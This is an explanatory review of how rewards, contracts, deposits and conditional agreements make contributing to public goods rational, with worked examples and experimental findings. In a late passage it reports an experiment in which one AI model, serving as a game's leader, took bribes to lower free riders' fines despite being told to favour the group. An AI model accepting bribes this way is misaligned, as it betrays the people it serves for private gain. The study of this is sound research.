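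*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) studies a population that pays a tax to support an institution that judges its members' reputations. The paper calculates the highest tax that rational members would willingly pay, though each would still prefer to let others pay it. The institution gives tax dodgers a bad reputation, and the paper also calculates how often it must audit people to stop dodging from spreading. Officials may take bribes for good reputations, so they need auditing too.

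A compulsory scheme may also displace people's own reasons for cooperating, and Bracht and colleagues cite evidence that rules imposed from outside can do this. A charge too small to make contributing profitable may then be worse than none, because it erodes goodwill. Members can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the charges in a binding contract.

### Voluntary reward funds

A group that cannot force anyone to pay could ask for voluntary payments into a reward fund. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, model such a fund with three kinds of players. Free riders pay nothing, contributors pay c for the public good, and rewarders pay c for the public good and also pay c′ into the fund. The fund is multiplied by r′ and split equally among contributors and rewarders, so free riders receive nothing from it.

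If m players contribute to the public good, each unit paid into the fund returns r′/m to the person who paid it. A contributor who pays c′ into the fund therefore loses

c′(1 − r′/m)

This is the formula for the original gap, with the fund's multiplier r′ in place of r and the number of contributors m in place of n. When m is larger than r′, each contributor earns more by leaving the fund to others. Contributing to the public good while leaving others to fund the rewards is called second-order free riding.

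Suppose the players in the running example can each pay 4 into a fund that grows by a factor of 2.5. If all four contribute to the public good and pay into the fund, each gains 10 from the public good, pays 4 into the fund and receives 10 from it, ending with 16. A player who stops paying into the fund while the others continue saves 4 but receives 2.50 less, ending with 17.50. Every player therefore has a reason to stop. Once the fund is empty, there is no reward for contributing, and players again earn more by free riding.

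Yet a single rewarder can start a fund. In a large population of free riders, a lone rewarder collects the whole fund, for a profit of c′(r′ − 1). For a fund to start this way in Sasaki and Uchida's game, the profit must exceed c, because a lone contributor gets nothing back from the public good. In the running example, the profit only has to exceed the gap. A lone rewarder loses 5 on the public good and makes 6 on the fund, earning 1, while most free riders meet no contributors and earn 0. If people copy those who earn more, rewarders spread. Contributors who do not pay into the fund then replace them, free riders replace the contributors, and the cycle begins again.

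This start requires a fund that grows. At r′ = 1, a lone rewarder gets back what they paid and still loses 5. Some funds may grow without outside money, for example if the members pool their money to buy something more cheaply. Otherwise somebody has to add money. If a sponsor adds 6 to every payment of 4, making it 10, four rewarders cost the sponsor 24, the same as paying each of them a fixed reward of 6.

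### When contributions outlast the fund

In Sasaki and Uchida's answer to second-order free riding, the reward fund collapses but contributions to the public good continue. They use a public good that requires at least k contributors instead of one that grows steadily with contributions. Every player receives 1 if the group reaches k and 1 − p otherwise, so p is the loss from falling short. A player's contribution matters most when exactly k − 1 others contribute. If p is large enough, contributing can therefore be worthwhile without a reward once it is common, although it is not worthwhile when it is rare.

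The fund gets the population past the point where contributing becomes more profitable than free riding. Rewarders spread among the free riders, and then contributors who do not pay into the fund replace the rewarders. The fund disappears, but free riders can no longer take over. If the good requires every member's contribution, everyone goes on contributing. If it requires only some members' contributions, the population settles into a stable mixture of contributors and free riders.

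The amount that must be at risk depends on how many contributors are required. In Sasaki and Uchida's example, groups have five members and a contribution costs 0.1. If all five must contribute, a member whose four partners contribute pays 0.1 to avoid losing p, so p must exceed 0.1. If three are enough, a member's contribution prevents the loss only when exactly two of the other four contribute. The chance of that is at most 0.375, so p must exceed about 0.27. With less at risk, the population keeps cycling or moves around a mixture of all three types.

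The fund can therefore start cooperation in games where cooperation can sustain itself. It cannot sustain itself in the running example, because the gap stays at 5 and nothing replaces the reward when the fund runs out. A fund could work in the earlier game, where the multiplier rises from 1 to 3. The first contributor loses 7.50, so with r′ = 2.5 a rewarder must pay more than 5 into the fund to make up for the loss. After the fund collapses, a player who free rides on three contributors earns 17.50 instead of 20, so full contribution continues.

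The result also assumes a very large population that meets in random groups. Players do not know one another, must take part in the game, and copy whichever choice earns more. In a small group that plays repeatedly, a free rider who benefits from the lone rewarder's contribution would earn 5 while the rewarder earned 1, so copying would work against the fund from the beginning.

### Making people pay for the rewards

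When contributions cannot sustain themselves, another mechanism has to deal with second-order free riders. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) combines a matching fund for rewards with pool punishment, in which members pay in advance for an authority that punishes free riders. In a very large population, pool punishment rarely starts without help, but the reward fund moves the population from free riding to pool punishment and then disappears. Pool punishment lasts because the authority also punishes members who do not help fund it. The group's voluntary payments are therefore replaced by a compulsory charge, similar to a tax.

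Sasaki and Uchida point out that if people are punished for not paying for punishment, somebody has to pay for that further punishment too. The authority in the 2015 model avoids this endless series of payments because it alone controls the incentives once it exists, but the group must still create an authority with the power to collect.

Members can also reward one another directly, without a fund, but the same problem arises. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) models players who interact with their neighbours and can pay to reward those who contribute. Contributors who do not reward others save this cost, which makes it much harder for rewarders to spread.

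An outside institution can subsidise the people who pay for rewards. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which some cooperators pay to reward other cooperators and some pay to punish defectors. Subsidising either group substantially improved both cooperation and welfare. Subsidising ordinary cooperators, who pay for neither, had little effect, perhaps partly because it also increases their advantage over those who pay for the incentives.

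In the model, someone who pays ε to reward each cooperator they meet earns less than an ordinary cooperator by ε times the share of cooperators in the population. This gap is largest when everyone cooperates, so a subsidy must be worth at least ε at that point to keep rewarders in the population. Someone who pays to punish defectors earns less than an ordinary cooperator only while there are defectors, so they need no subsidy once everyone cooperates.

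## Payments the players agree among themselves

The members of a group can also arrange the payments themselves, without a state or a sponsor, by signing a contract. The contract specifies payments among them that depend on what each one does. Whatever one player pays, the others receive, so the payments sum to zero, as they do under Falkinger's scheme. But under a contract, players owe only what they have agreed to pay. They still need a court or some other authority to enforce it.

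### How a contract closes the gap

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested contracts on AI systems using a three-player public goods game. Each player starts with 1 and either keeps it or contributes it. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contribution costs 1 and gives 0.50 to each player. The gap between a contribution's cost and the contributor's own return is therefore 0.50. Everyone ends with 1 if nobody contributes and 1.50 if everybody does.

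Suppose the three sign a contract under which each free rider pays 0.30 to each of the other two players.

| Others who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from free riding | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 |

A free rider now pays out 0.60, which is more than the gap, so contributing is the dominant choice. Players also receive 0.30 from every other free rider, but they receive it whether or not they contribute themselves, so it does not affect their decision. In a group of n players, a payment of t from each free rider to each of the other members is enough if

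(n − 1)t > G

The running example has four players and a gap of 5, so t must exceed 1.67. With t = 2, in every case each player earns what they would under Falkinger's scheme at a rate of 0.6.

The players could also write the contract as a reward, with each contributor collecting 0.30 from each of the others, and the net payments would be the same. Under either version, two players who make the same choice owe each other nothing on balance, and a free rider pays each contributor 0.30. Rewards and penalties can differ greatly in cost for an outside sponsor, but they are equivalent for players who pay each other.

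If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out. The players can therefore set the payment far above the minimum at no cost to themselves, as long as nobody makes a mistake.

### Getting everyone to sign

Suppose the contract takes effect only if all three players sign it. A player who expects both of the others to sign ends with 1.50 by signing and 1 by refusing, because without the contract nobody contributes. If either of the others refuses, the contract fails whatever the player does and the player ends with 1, so signing is never worse than refusing.

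But if everyone refuses, no player can gain by signing alone, so universal refusal is still a Nash equilibrium. A refund without a bonus has the same weakness. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal refusal is also subgame perfect, a stricter condition that requires players to choose their best responses at every later stage, including those they never reach.

The requirement that everyone sign is essential. If the contract instead binds only those who sign it, and a signer who free rides owes the other players more than the gap, all signers contribute and those who stay out free ride.

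| Others who sign | Earnings from signing | Earnings from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Signing now has the same effect as contributing, and the player again loses 0.50 in every row, so the contract has only moved the free-rider problem from contributing to signing.

A contract could also take effect once a minimum number of players have signed. If the minimum is three in the running example, three signers gain 5 each, and none of them wants to withdraw, because the contract would then lapse and they would gain nothing. The fourth player gains 15 by staying out and would gain only 10 by signing. Three players therefore sign in equilibrium, though each of them would rather be the one who stays out. To get all four contributions, the contract has to require all four signatures.

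This rule gives every member a veto, which matters most when some benefit less than others. In the earlier example where a contribution of 10 returned only 1 to the fourth player, full contribution gave the others a gain of 10 each but left the fourth with a loss of 6, so the fourth would refuse to sign. To solve this, the contract can require each of the others to pay the fourth player 3 once everyone has signed. They then gain 7 each and the fourth gains 3. The penalty for free riding must also exceed the fourth player's gap of 9.

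But the fourth player can hold out for more. The other three gain nothing without the contract, so they are better off signing as long as each pays less than 10. The players may all want a contract and still fail to agree on how to divide the gain.

### Why separate promises can fail

Each player could make a promise alone, such as "I will pay you if you contribute," instead of negotiating a joint contract. Jackson and Wilkie (2005) found in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* that binding promises of this kind, made before a game, do not always lead to an efficient outcome, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracting costs nothing.

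The problem can arise in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players, Ana and Ben, earn the following amounts.

| Own choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | −2 |
| Defect | 16 | 0 |

A player earns 6 less by cooperating than by defecting if the other cooperates, and 2 less if the other defects. If each promises to pay the other 7 for cooperating, cooperating is the dominant strategy for both. The payments then cancel out and each player earns 10.

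But Ana can do better by changing her promise. She promises to give back the 7 if she cooperates, which cancels Ben's offer and makes defecting her dominant choice again. She also promises Ben 3 if he cooperates. Ben can now expect Ana to defect, in which case he earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he cooperates. Ana earns 16 and pays Ben 3, which leaves her with 13 instead of 10.

Ben can do the same. Either player can secure almost 14, whatever the other has promised, by cancelling that promise and paying slightly more than 2. Together they can never earn more than 20, so at least one of them could always earn more by doing this. No pair of promises that leads both to cooperate is therefore an equilibrium.

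The trick works because a player gives up less by cooperating when the other defects, so Ana can defect and get Ben to cooperate for a small payment. In a two-player public goods game, contributing instead of free riding lowers a player's earnings by the same amount whatever the other does. A player who free rides and pays the other that amount to contribute therefore earns exactly as much as if both contributed. Promises to pay that amount can be an equilibrium, but they leave both players indifferent between contributing and free riding.

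A joint contract prevents the trick, because neither player can change the terms alone. If Ana proposes terms that favour her, Ben can refuse to sign. *Alternate contracts for side payments* extends Jackson and Wilkie's analysis to two players who take turns making binding offers, and finds that taking turns supports more efficiency of a certain type than making offers simultaneously.

### Letting others set the payments

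Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, proposed the compensation mechanism, which has two stages. In the first stage, the players announce the payments, and in the second they choose what to do. No player can set the price they pay or receive, which rules out tricks like Ana's.

A three-player version fits the game from *CoopEval*. If player A contributes, A loses 0.50 on balance, and players B and C each gain 0.50. B announces how much C must pay A for contributing, and C announces how much B must pay A.

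Suppose the two payments to A total less than 0.50, so A will free ride. At least one of them must then be below 0.25. If it is C's payment, C would gain from A's contribution, which is worth 0.50 to C. C cannot change this payment but can raise the one B must make until A is willing to contribute. If B's payment is the low one, B can raise C's in the same way. A therefore does not free ride in any subgame perfect equilibrium.

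The same argument applies to B's and C's contributions, so all three contribute. If all the announced payments are equal, they cancel out and each player ends with 1.50. The budget balances even if somebody announces a strange amount, because every payment goes from one player to another.

With only two players, no third person can set the price, so each player pays or receives according to the other's announcement and owes a penalty if the two announcements differ.

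The main condition for Varian's mechanism is that the players know what a contribution is worth to the others. The authority that enforces the payments does not need to know this. A player can also end up worse off than without the mechanism if somebody announces the wrong amount by mistake. The group could prevent this by holding a final vote in which everyone must approve the result. But everyone rejecting the result is then again an equilibrium, because a single vote in favour changes nothing.

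### Agreements without payments

Players can also make their contributions depend on each other without paying anyone. In the conditional contribution mechanism, each player offers to contribute if at least k others do. The mechanism selects the largest group of contributors whose conditions all hold, and these players must contribute.

If all four players in the running example offer to contribute on condition that the other three do, all four contribute and gain 10 each. A player who switches to "never" cannot free ride, because the other three then don't contribute either, and the player gains 0 instead of 10.

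Looser offers leave room for free riding. If three players each ask for only two other contributors, the fourth can say "never" and gain 15. Everyone saying "never" also remains an equilibrium, because one player cannot start cooperation alone. Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, proves that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome exactly when nobody is worse off than if no one contributed. In the running example, that allows zero, two, three or four contributors, but not one, because a lone contributor would lose 5.

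Reischmann therefore studies what happens when the same group plays repeatedly. In the model, players do not switch to an offer that immediately makes them worse off, and they avoid offers that could later leave them contributing and worse off than they are now. Under these assumptions, an outcome lasts only if no player can be made better off without making another worse off, and everyone who benefits from the public good does better than if nobody contributed.

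In the running example, only outcomes with three or four contributors meet this standard. With two contributors, the two free riders gain 10 each and the contributors gain nothing. Either free rider can safely offer to contribute on the condition that the other three do, because they would still gain 10 if all four contributed. Once both have made this offer, all four contribute.

The mechanism resembles an assurance contract, except that the players' offers determine the threshold, whereas an entrepreneur might set it too high. It needs no payments between members, no compulsory participation and no information about what the good is worth to each member, but it must hold players to their offers once the conditions are met.

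In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) tested conditional offers with 195 participants in Heidelberg. Groups of five played for 20 periods. In each period, players could keep 10 points or contribute them. Each contribution gave 6 points to every member, including the contributor, who therefore lost 4 points by contributing. Players in some groups could make conditional offers, while those in other groups could only choose whether to contribute.

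Groups with and without conditional offers contributed at similar rates at first, but contributions then declined in the groups without them. In the last ten periods, members contributed 93 per cent of the time with conditional offers and 60 per cent without them. In a second version, each player had a 20 per cent chance of gaining nothing from the project, and no player knew how much it was worth to the others. Players who did benefit contributed 81 per cent of the time with conditional offers and 53 per cent without them.

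In the first version, at least four of the five members contributed in every group in each of the last four periods. In the second, contributions fell sharply at the end because some players tried to free ride on a group that had settled on cooperating, and the other members' conditions were then no longer met. A conditional agreement can therefore break down faster than ordinary giving when somebody makes a mistake.

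Across both versions, 14 of the 20 groups with conditional offers settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient. Of the 19 ordinary groups, eight settled on a stable outcome, which was inefficient in four cases. The model predicted less accurately how groups reached these outcomes. More than 90 per cent of offers were at least as good as the player's previous one given what the others had done, but only about half also avoided the risk of exploitation.

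### Contracts between language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation by having language models play against each other. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

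The researchers told each model to earn as many points as it could and matched the models in every combination. The models played four games: the three-player public goods game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other, and a game in which one player decides whether to trust another with an investment.

When contracts were available, each model proposed one. A proposal set a whole number of points for each action, which any player taking that action would receive from the others or pay to them. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and each decided whether to sign the winner. The contract took effect only if all of them signed.

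Mediators worked similarly but without payments. Each model proposed a plan for a mediator, a third party that chooses for the players who ask it to. A good plan for the public goods game is to contribute if all three players delegate and to free ride otherwise. Delegating is then never worse than free riding, and it is better if both other players delegate.

The table also includes repetition, in which the same models played each other again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round. The first results column rescales earnings so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last two columns show average earnings in the public goods game, where 1 means nobody contributes and 1.50 means everybody does.

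| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods game | Public goods game, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models free rode in the public goods game. With contracts, they achieved 88 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 47 per cent with mediators and 33 per cent with repetition. The researchers also tried two versions of a reputation system, in which models met new partners each round and could see those partners' past choices. These scored only 0.32 and 0.23 on the scale for all four games.

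A contract for this game is easy to design. Free riding earns 0.50 more than contributing and payments are whole numbers, so any contract that pays at least 1 more for contributing than for free riding makes contributing the better choice. Under 94 per cent of the proposed contracts, contributing was never worse than free riding and sometimes better. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all players signed the winning contract even more often. Universal refusal was an equilibrium here too, but the models rarely ended up in it.

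Mediators did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The last column of the table shows the results if users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The weaker models then lose users, and all three mechanisms lead to almost full contribution. Without a mechanism, the same switching eliminates the few remaining contributions.

Contracts also moved a lot of money between players. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than a player earns when everyone cooperates, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than a player earns when nobody cooperates. Both figures varied widely between runs. The rules allowed payments larger than the gain from cooperating, which is only 0.50 per player. Under a contract with a penalty of 10, a player who free rides by mistake loses far more than it could gain from cooperation.

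Weaker models may also find contracts hard to understand. In a Stag Hunt, where each player does best to cooperate if the other does, contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. GPT-4o averaged 3.5 points out of 5 with contracts available, compared with 4.4 when it played the same partner repeatedly.

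## How an agent can check the condition before acting

An agent, whether a person or a computer program, can work out whether contributing pays before committing any money. If the sponsor offers a fixed reward, the check takes four steps:

1. Find the cost of a contribution (c), the multiplier (r), the group size (n) and the reward (s).
2. Divide r by n to get the share of a contribution that comes back to the contributor.
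3. Subtract this share from 1 and multiply by c. The result is the gap, G.
4. Contribute if s is above G, and free ride if it is below.

In the running example, G is 5, so a reward of 6 is enough and a reward of 4 is not. If the sponsor also pays free riders, s is the difference between the two payments. A sponsor who gives everyone 3 and contributors another 4 spends 7 on each contributor, but s is only 4, so free riding still earns more.

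If the reward is above the cost c, an agent can tell that contributing is rational without knowing the multiplier or the group size, because the gap the reward must cover is always smaller than c. This also holds when the multiplier changes with the number of contributors, as long as an extra contribution never shrinks the pot.

For smaller rewards, an agent who knows r only roughly can use the lowest plausible value. If r may be as low as 1.2, G is 7, so a reward above 7 is safe. An agent who cares only about average earnings can use the average of r. If 1.2 and 2 are equally likely, the average is 1.6 and G is 6. An agent unsure of the group size can use the largest plausible one, because for the same r, a contributor gets back less of their own contribution in a larger group.

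### What the agent needs to know about the others

Under some schemes, the agent also has to predict what the other players will do.

| Scheme | Contributing pays if | Forecast needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward s | s > G | None |
| Contract under which each free rider pays t to each other member | (n − 1)t > G | None, once the contract is in force |
| Shared budget P | The average share of P exceeds G | How many others will contribute |
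| Bonus b if everyone contributes | b × (chance that all others contribute) > G | Whether every other player will contribute |

In the shared-budget example, an agent doesn't need to estimate how many others will contribute if the budget is below 5 or above 20, but it does if the budget is 12.

An agent that is unsure how many others will contribute has to average its possible shares of the reward, because putting the average number of contributors into the formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that none or all of the three others will contribute. On average 1.5 others contribute, and 12 divided among 2.5 contributors is 4.80, which is below the gap. But a contributor would receive 12 half the time and 3 the other half, or 7.50 on average, which is above the gap, so contributing pays.

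With an all-or-nothing bonus of 6, contributing is rational only if there is at least a 5/6 chance (about 83 per cent) that the three others all contribute. If an agent is 95 per cent sure of each of two players and 90 per cent sure of the third, and they decide independently, the chance is 81 per cent, slightly too low. The agent therefore needs to estimate how likely each of the other players is to contribute.

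### Why people miss dominant choices

People may not notice when contributing is dominant. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence that bidders in sealed-bid auctions offer more than an item is worth to them, and that applicants to schools and training programmes misreport their preferences, although honesty is dominant in both cases.

An agent can go wrong by comparing the worst result of one choice with the best result of the other. With a reward of 6, a player who contributes alone earns 1, while a player who free rides on three contributors earns 15. Under Li's 2017 theory of obvious dominance, a choice is obviously dominant if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. Contributing would meet this standard only if the reward were at least 20, the level at which a lone contributor would earn 15. A sponsor would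 therefore have to pay four times the gap to convince players who make this comparison.

Zhang argues that people can find a dominant choice more easily by comparing neighbouring choices while holding the others' behaviour fixed. In one example, two players each pick a number from 0 to K, and each earns their own number plus a large multiple of the other's. A player who raises their number by 1 always earns 1 more, so picking K is clearly best, although it isn't obviously dominant. The same reasoning applies to a public goods game in which players choose how much to give. If each unit contributed returns 0.50 from the pot and earns a reward of 0.60, giving one more unit always adds 0.10 to the player's earnings.

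Zhang predicts that people choose better when the rules draw attention to this comparison. In an auction experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, some bidders submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising price determine the result. This roughly halved the difference in mistakes between an ordinary sealed auction and an open one, though the bidders may also have learned from the feedback. A sponsor could similarly tell players how much more they will earn by contributing, whatever the others do.

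### Mistakes and broken promises

So far the check has assumed that the sponsor pays every contributor and nobody else. Let p be the probability that the sponsor recognises a contributor, q the probability that it mistakes a free rider for one, and v the probability that it pays what it owes. On average, a contributor then receives vps and a free rider receives vqs. Contributing pays if

v·s·(p − q) > G

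| Agent's beliefs | p | q | v | r | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The sponsor makes mistakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 6.25 |
| The sponsor may also fail to pay | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 7.81 |
| The multiplier may also be low | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10.94 |

In the last row, even a reward equal to the full cost of contributing is too small. An agent who has these doubts about payment and does not know r or n needs a reward above c/(v(p − q)), about 15.63, to be sure that contributing has a higher expected payoff than free riding. If the sponsor is as likely to pay a free rider as a contributor, no reward is large enough.

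Missing a contributor and paying a free rider weaken the incentive equally, because only the difference between p and q matters. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, derive the same result for fines, which may hit contributors or miss free riders. In their experiment, both kinds of error reduced contributions by similar amounts. Participants would pay more to prevent wrongful fines than missed ones, but no more than income-maximising people would, since a wrongful fine costs its victim money and a missed one saves the free rider money.

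With rewards, the two errors affect the sponsor's spending differently. If the sponsor misses a tenth of contributors and never pays free riders, the reward must exceed 5.56. When all four players contribute, the sponsor pays 90 per cent of the four rewards on average, about 20 in total, the same as without errors. If the sponsor instead recognises every contributor but would pay a tenth of free riders, the reward must again exceed 5.56. The sponsor then pays all four players, about 22.22 in total. It spends the extra 2.22 even though nobody free rides, because the chance of being paid for free riding raises the reward needed to make contributing rational.

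An honest sponsor also spends more if the players distrust it. If they think there is only an 80 per cent chance that the sponsor will pay, the reward must exceed 6.25, so a sponsor who always pays spends 25 instead of 20.

The reward may also depend on how many people contribute. Suppose a sponsor promises 6 to each contributor but has only 12, and splits the money equally when it runs short. A player then receives 6 if at most one other player contributes, 4 if two others do and 3 if all three do, so contributing is no longer dominant. To rely on a fixed reward whatever the others do, an agent should check that the sponsor has enough to pay all four players, in this case 24.

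### Deposits and automatic payment

According to Monderer and Tennenholtz, any promised reward assumes that the sponsor can observe what the players choose and that the players believe the sponsor will pay. In the formula above, the first assumption concerns p and q, and the second concerns v.

A sponsor can raise v by depositing the money with a third party before the players decide. Published rules can raise p and lower q if they state what counts as a contribution and what evidence the sponsor accepts. They also let an agent check these probabilities against past decisions.

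The players can also make the deposits themselves. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a scheme in which each player decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral body. If everyone pays, the body returns the deposits only to those who then contribute. If anyone refuses, it returns all the deposits and everyone plays the ordinary game.

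The deposit has to exceed what a player saves by free riding. If each of the four players deposits 6, a player who free rides saves 5 but loses the deposit, so contributing is dominant and each player gains 10. As with a contract that everyone must sign, paying the deposit is never worse than refusing, but it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse.

If the neutral body charges a fee, paying can be worse than refusing. With a fee of 5 per cent, a player who deposits 6 loses 0.30 if somebody else refuses. But the player gains 9.70 if everyone pays, so paying is worthwhile on average if the chance that all the others pay is above 3 per cent.

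The neutral body only has to keep a free rider's deposit, so it doesn't need to collect fines. It can also leave the players to prove that they contributed. Gerber and Wichardt therefore recommend the scheme for international agreements, such as climate treaties, where no authority can punish a country that breaks its word.

However, the scheme requires more money up front. A player who has only 10 can contribute at most about 6.67, because the other 3.33 is needed for the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large project into stages so that players can reuse their returned deposits.

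The third party can also be a computer program. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that holds money and pays it out under rules that nobody can change afterwards. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies players who use such contracts to commit to how they will respond to what the others do. Each player deposits the most they might have to contribute. Another contract then finds a set of contributions that fits all the commitments, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits.

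For public goods games, they recommend promising to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. If all four players in the example make this promise, everyone contributing 10 satisfies the promises. Suppose one player commits to contribute nothing. When the other three contribute 10, each sees an average of 6.67 and reduces their contribution to 6. Repeating this lowers their contributions to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. The program runs through these steps before any money moves, so the free rider gains nothing. A player who makes the matching promise never loses money, because the others contribute at least as much on average and the pot grows.

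If everyone promises to match the average contribution, they also keep their promises when nobody contributes anything. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that the players end up with the result they all prefer, so the program has to look for the highest contributions that satisfy the promises.

Automatic payment removes doubt about whether the sponsor will pay, but it does little to show who contributed. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) describes a contract for selling goods that the seller delivers outside the blockchain. The contract cannot confirm delivery itself, so it depends on a message from the buyer, who might not send it. To encourage honesty, it makes both sides deposit extra money, which they get back at the end. The researchers proved that the code works correctly, assuming both sides follow the procedure to the end. A smart contract for a public good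 can record payments into a pot, but it cannot verify contributions made outside the blockchain, such as a resident leaving the car at home.

*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses deposits when the evidence is only probably right. A scheme can produce any pattern of earnings its designer wants only if the evidence reveals essentially everything that happened in the game. Making contributing profitable takes much less information, since the formula above requires only that p be larger than q. But weaker evidence requires larger payments. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, the reward in the example must exceed 50.

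### Dishonest administrators

The gap also changes if an administrator takes money from the pot. If the administrator steals 40 per cent of the doubled pot, the players receive only 1.2 times what they put in, so the gap rises from 5 to 7. If the administrator takes more than half, the players lose money as a group by contributing. A sponsor's reward of 9 would still make contributing the better choice for each player until the administrator had taken 80 per cent, when the gap would reach 9. An agent who cares about the group's result should therefore also check that the players get back at least what they contributed.

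*Public Good Provision with a Governor* (Anwar, Matros and SenGupta, 2022) shows that people can contribute even if a governor steals all the money. In the simplest case, two citizens can each pay 1 into a fund, and one of them is audited at random. If the audited citizen has not paid, they must pay 1 plus a penalty. The governor decides how much of the fund to spend on the public good and keeps the rest. If the governor keeps everything, contributing costs 1, while free riding has a 50% chance of costing 1 plus the penalty. With a penalty above 1, both citizens therefore contribute, even though they receive no public good.

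A governor's concern for reputation can replace the penalty. In the model, a governor who provides less than the citizens expect suffers the same loss however large the shortfall. If this loss is large enough, the governor spends the whole fund when it is as large as expected, and steals all of it when it is too small to meet expectations. If both citizens are expected to contribute, a free rider who escapes the audit leaves 1 in the fund instead of 2, and the governor keeps it. Each citizen then has a reason to contribute even without a penalty, if the good is worth more to the two of them together than it costs.

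Corrupt officials may also sell the reward. If a free rider can collect s by paying a bribe of b, contributing earns more than bribing only if

s − G > s − b, which means b > G

The reward drops out of the condition, so raising it does not help. In the example, free riding is the better choice again if an official accepts any bribe below 5.

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested bribery among AI models in 4,320 games of 15 rounds each. In each game, one of the five players was a leader who could fine the others, and they could offer the leader money. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the leader, free riders could lower their fines by offering it money, and instructing it to put the group's earnings first did not prevent this. Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely used bribes, but their leaders set fines so badly that the fines used up much of the gain from cooperation.

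The researchers also tried publishing each player's contributions, offers to the leader and fines, which had mixed effects on contributions. When one player always free rode and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publishing the records significantly reduced the group's earnings. Baltaji and Varshney point out that disclosure does not remove a leader's conflict of interest or give the other players power over the leader. Players may also learn from the records that free riding goes unpunished. Published records help an agent estimate p, q and v, but an agent that estimates them honestly may stop contributing.

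### How many comparisons it takes

In the basic game with a fixed reward, the agent has to compare the reward with the gap only once, because the gap is the same whatever the others do. If the gap or the reward changes with the number of contributors, the agent has to compare contributing with free riding for each possible number of other contributors, from 0 to n − 1, which takes n comparisons.

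The work grows much faster if it matters which of the others contribute. Each of the n − 1 others can contribute or not, so there are 2^(n−1) cases to check for each player.

| Players | Comparisons if only the number matters | Comparisons per player if identities matter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 524,288 |
| 100 | 100 | About 6 × 10^29 |

A player has few cases to check if only a few neighbours affect their earnings. Someone who depends on three neighbours has eight, even in a group of a hundred.

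An agent can also stop checking once it finds one case in which free riding earns more, since that proves contributing is not dominant. In many games, it can guess which case to check first. For example, if contributors share a reward budget, a contributor does worst when everybody else contributes too.

### The difficulty of designing payments

The sponsor's task can be harder than the agent's. If the sponsor wants one particular outcome, such as full contribution, Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem directly gives the cheapest payments that lead to it. Finding the cheapest payments becomes difficult when the sponsor would accept any of several outcomes.

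Monderer and Tennenholtz stated that this problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that always solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and such a method would make thousands of other problems solvable in polynomial time too. One of these is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. Monderer and Tennenholtz translated such formulas into games in which payments costing at most 2 were supposed to exist exactly when the formula can be made true.

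Seven years later, Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) reported in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* that the proof was wrong, because such payments also exist for formulas that can never be true. The question stayed open until Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) proved in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* that the problem is NP-hard with six players, and also with two players who avoid a choice if a random mixture of other choices does better.

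In *Game Implementation*, Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) then showed that two players are enough without this extra condition, even if the sponsor can spend nothing in the end. The difficulty lies mainly in deciding which acceptable action should beat each action the sponsor wants to prevent. The running example is easy because each player can only contribute or free ride and the sponsor wants everyone to contribute, so there is only one acceptable action for each player.

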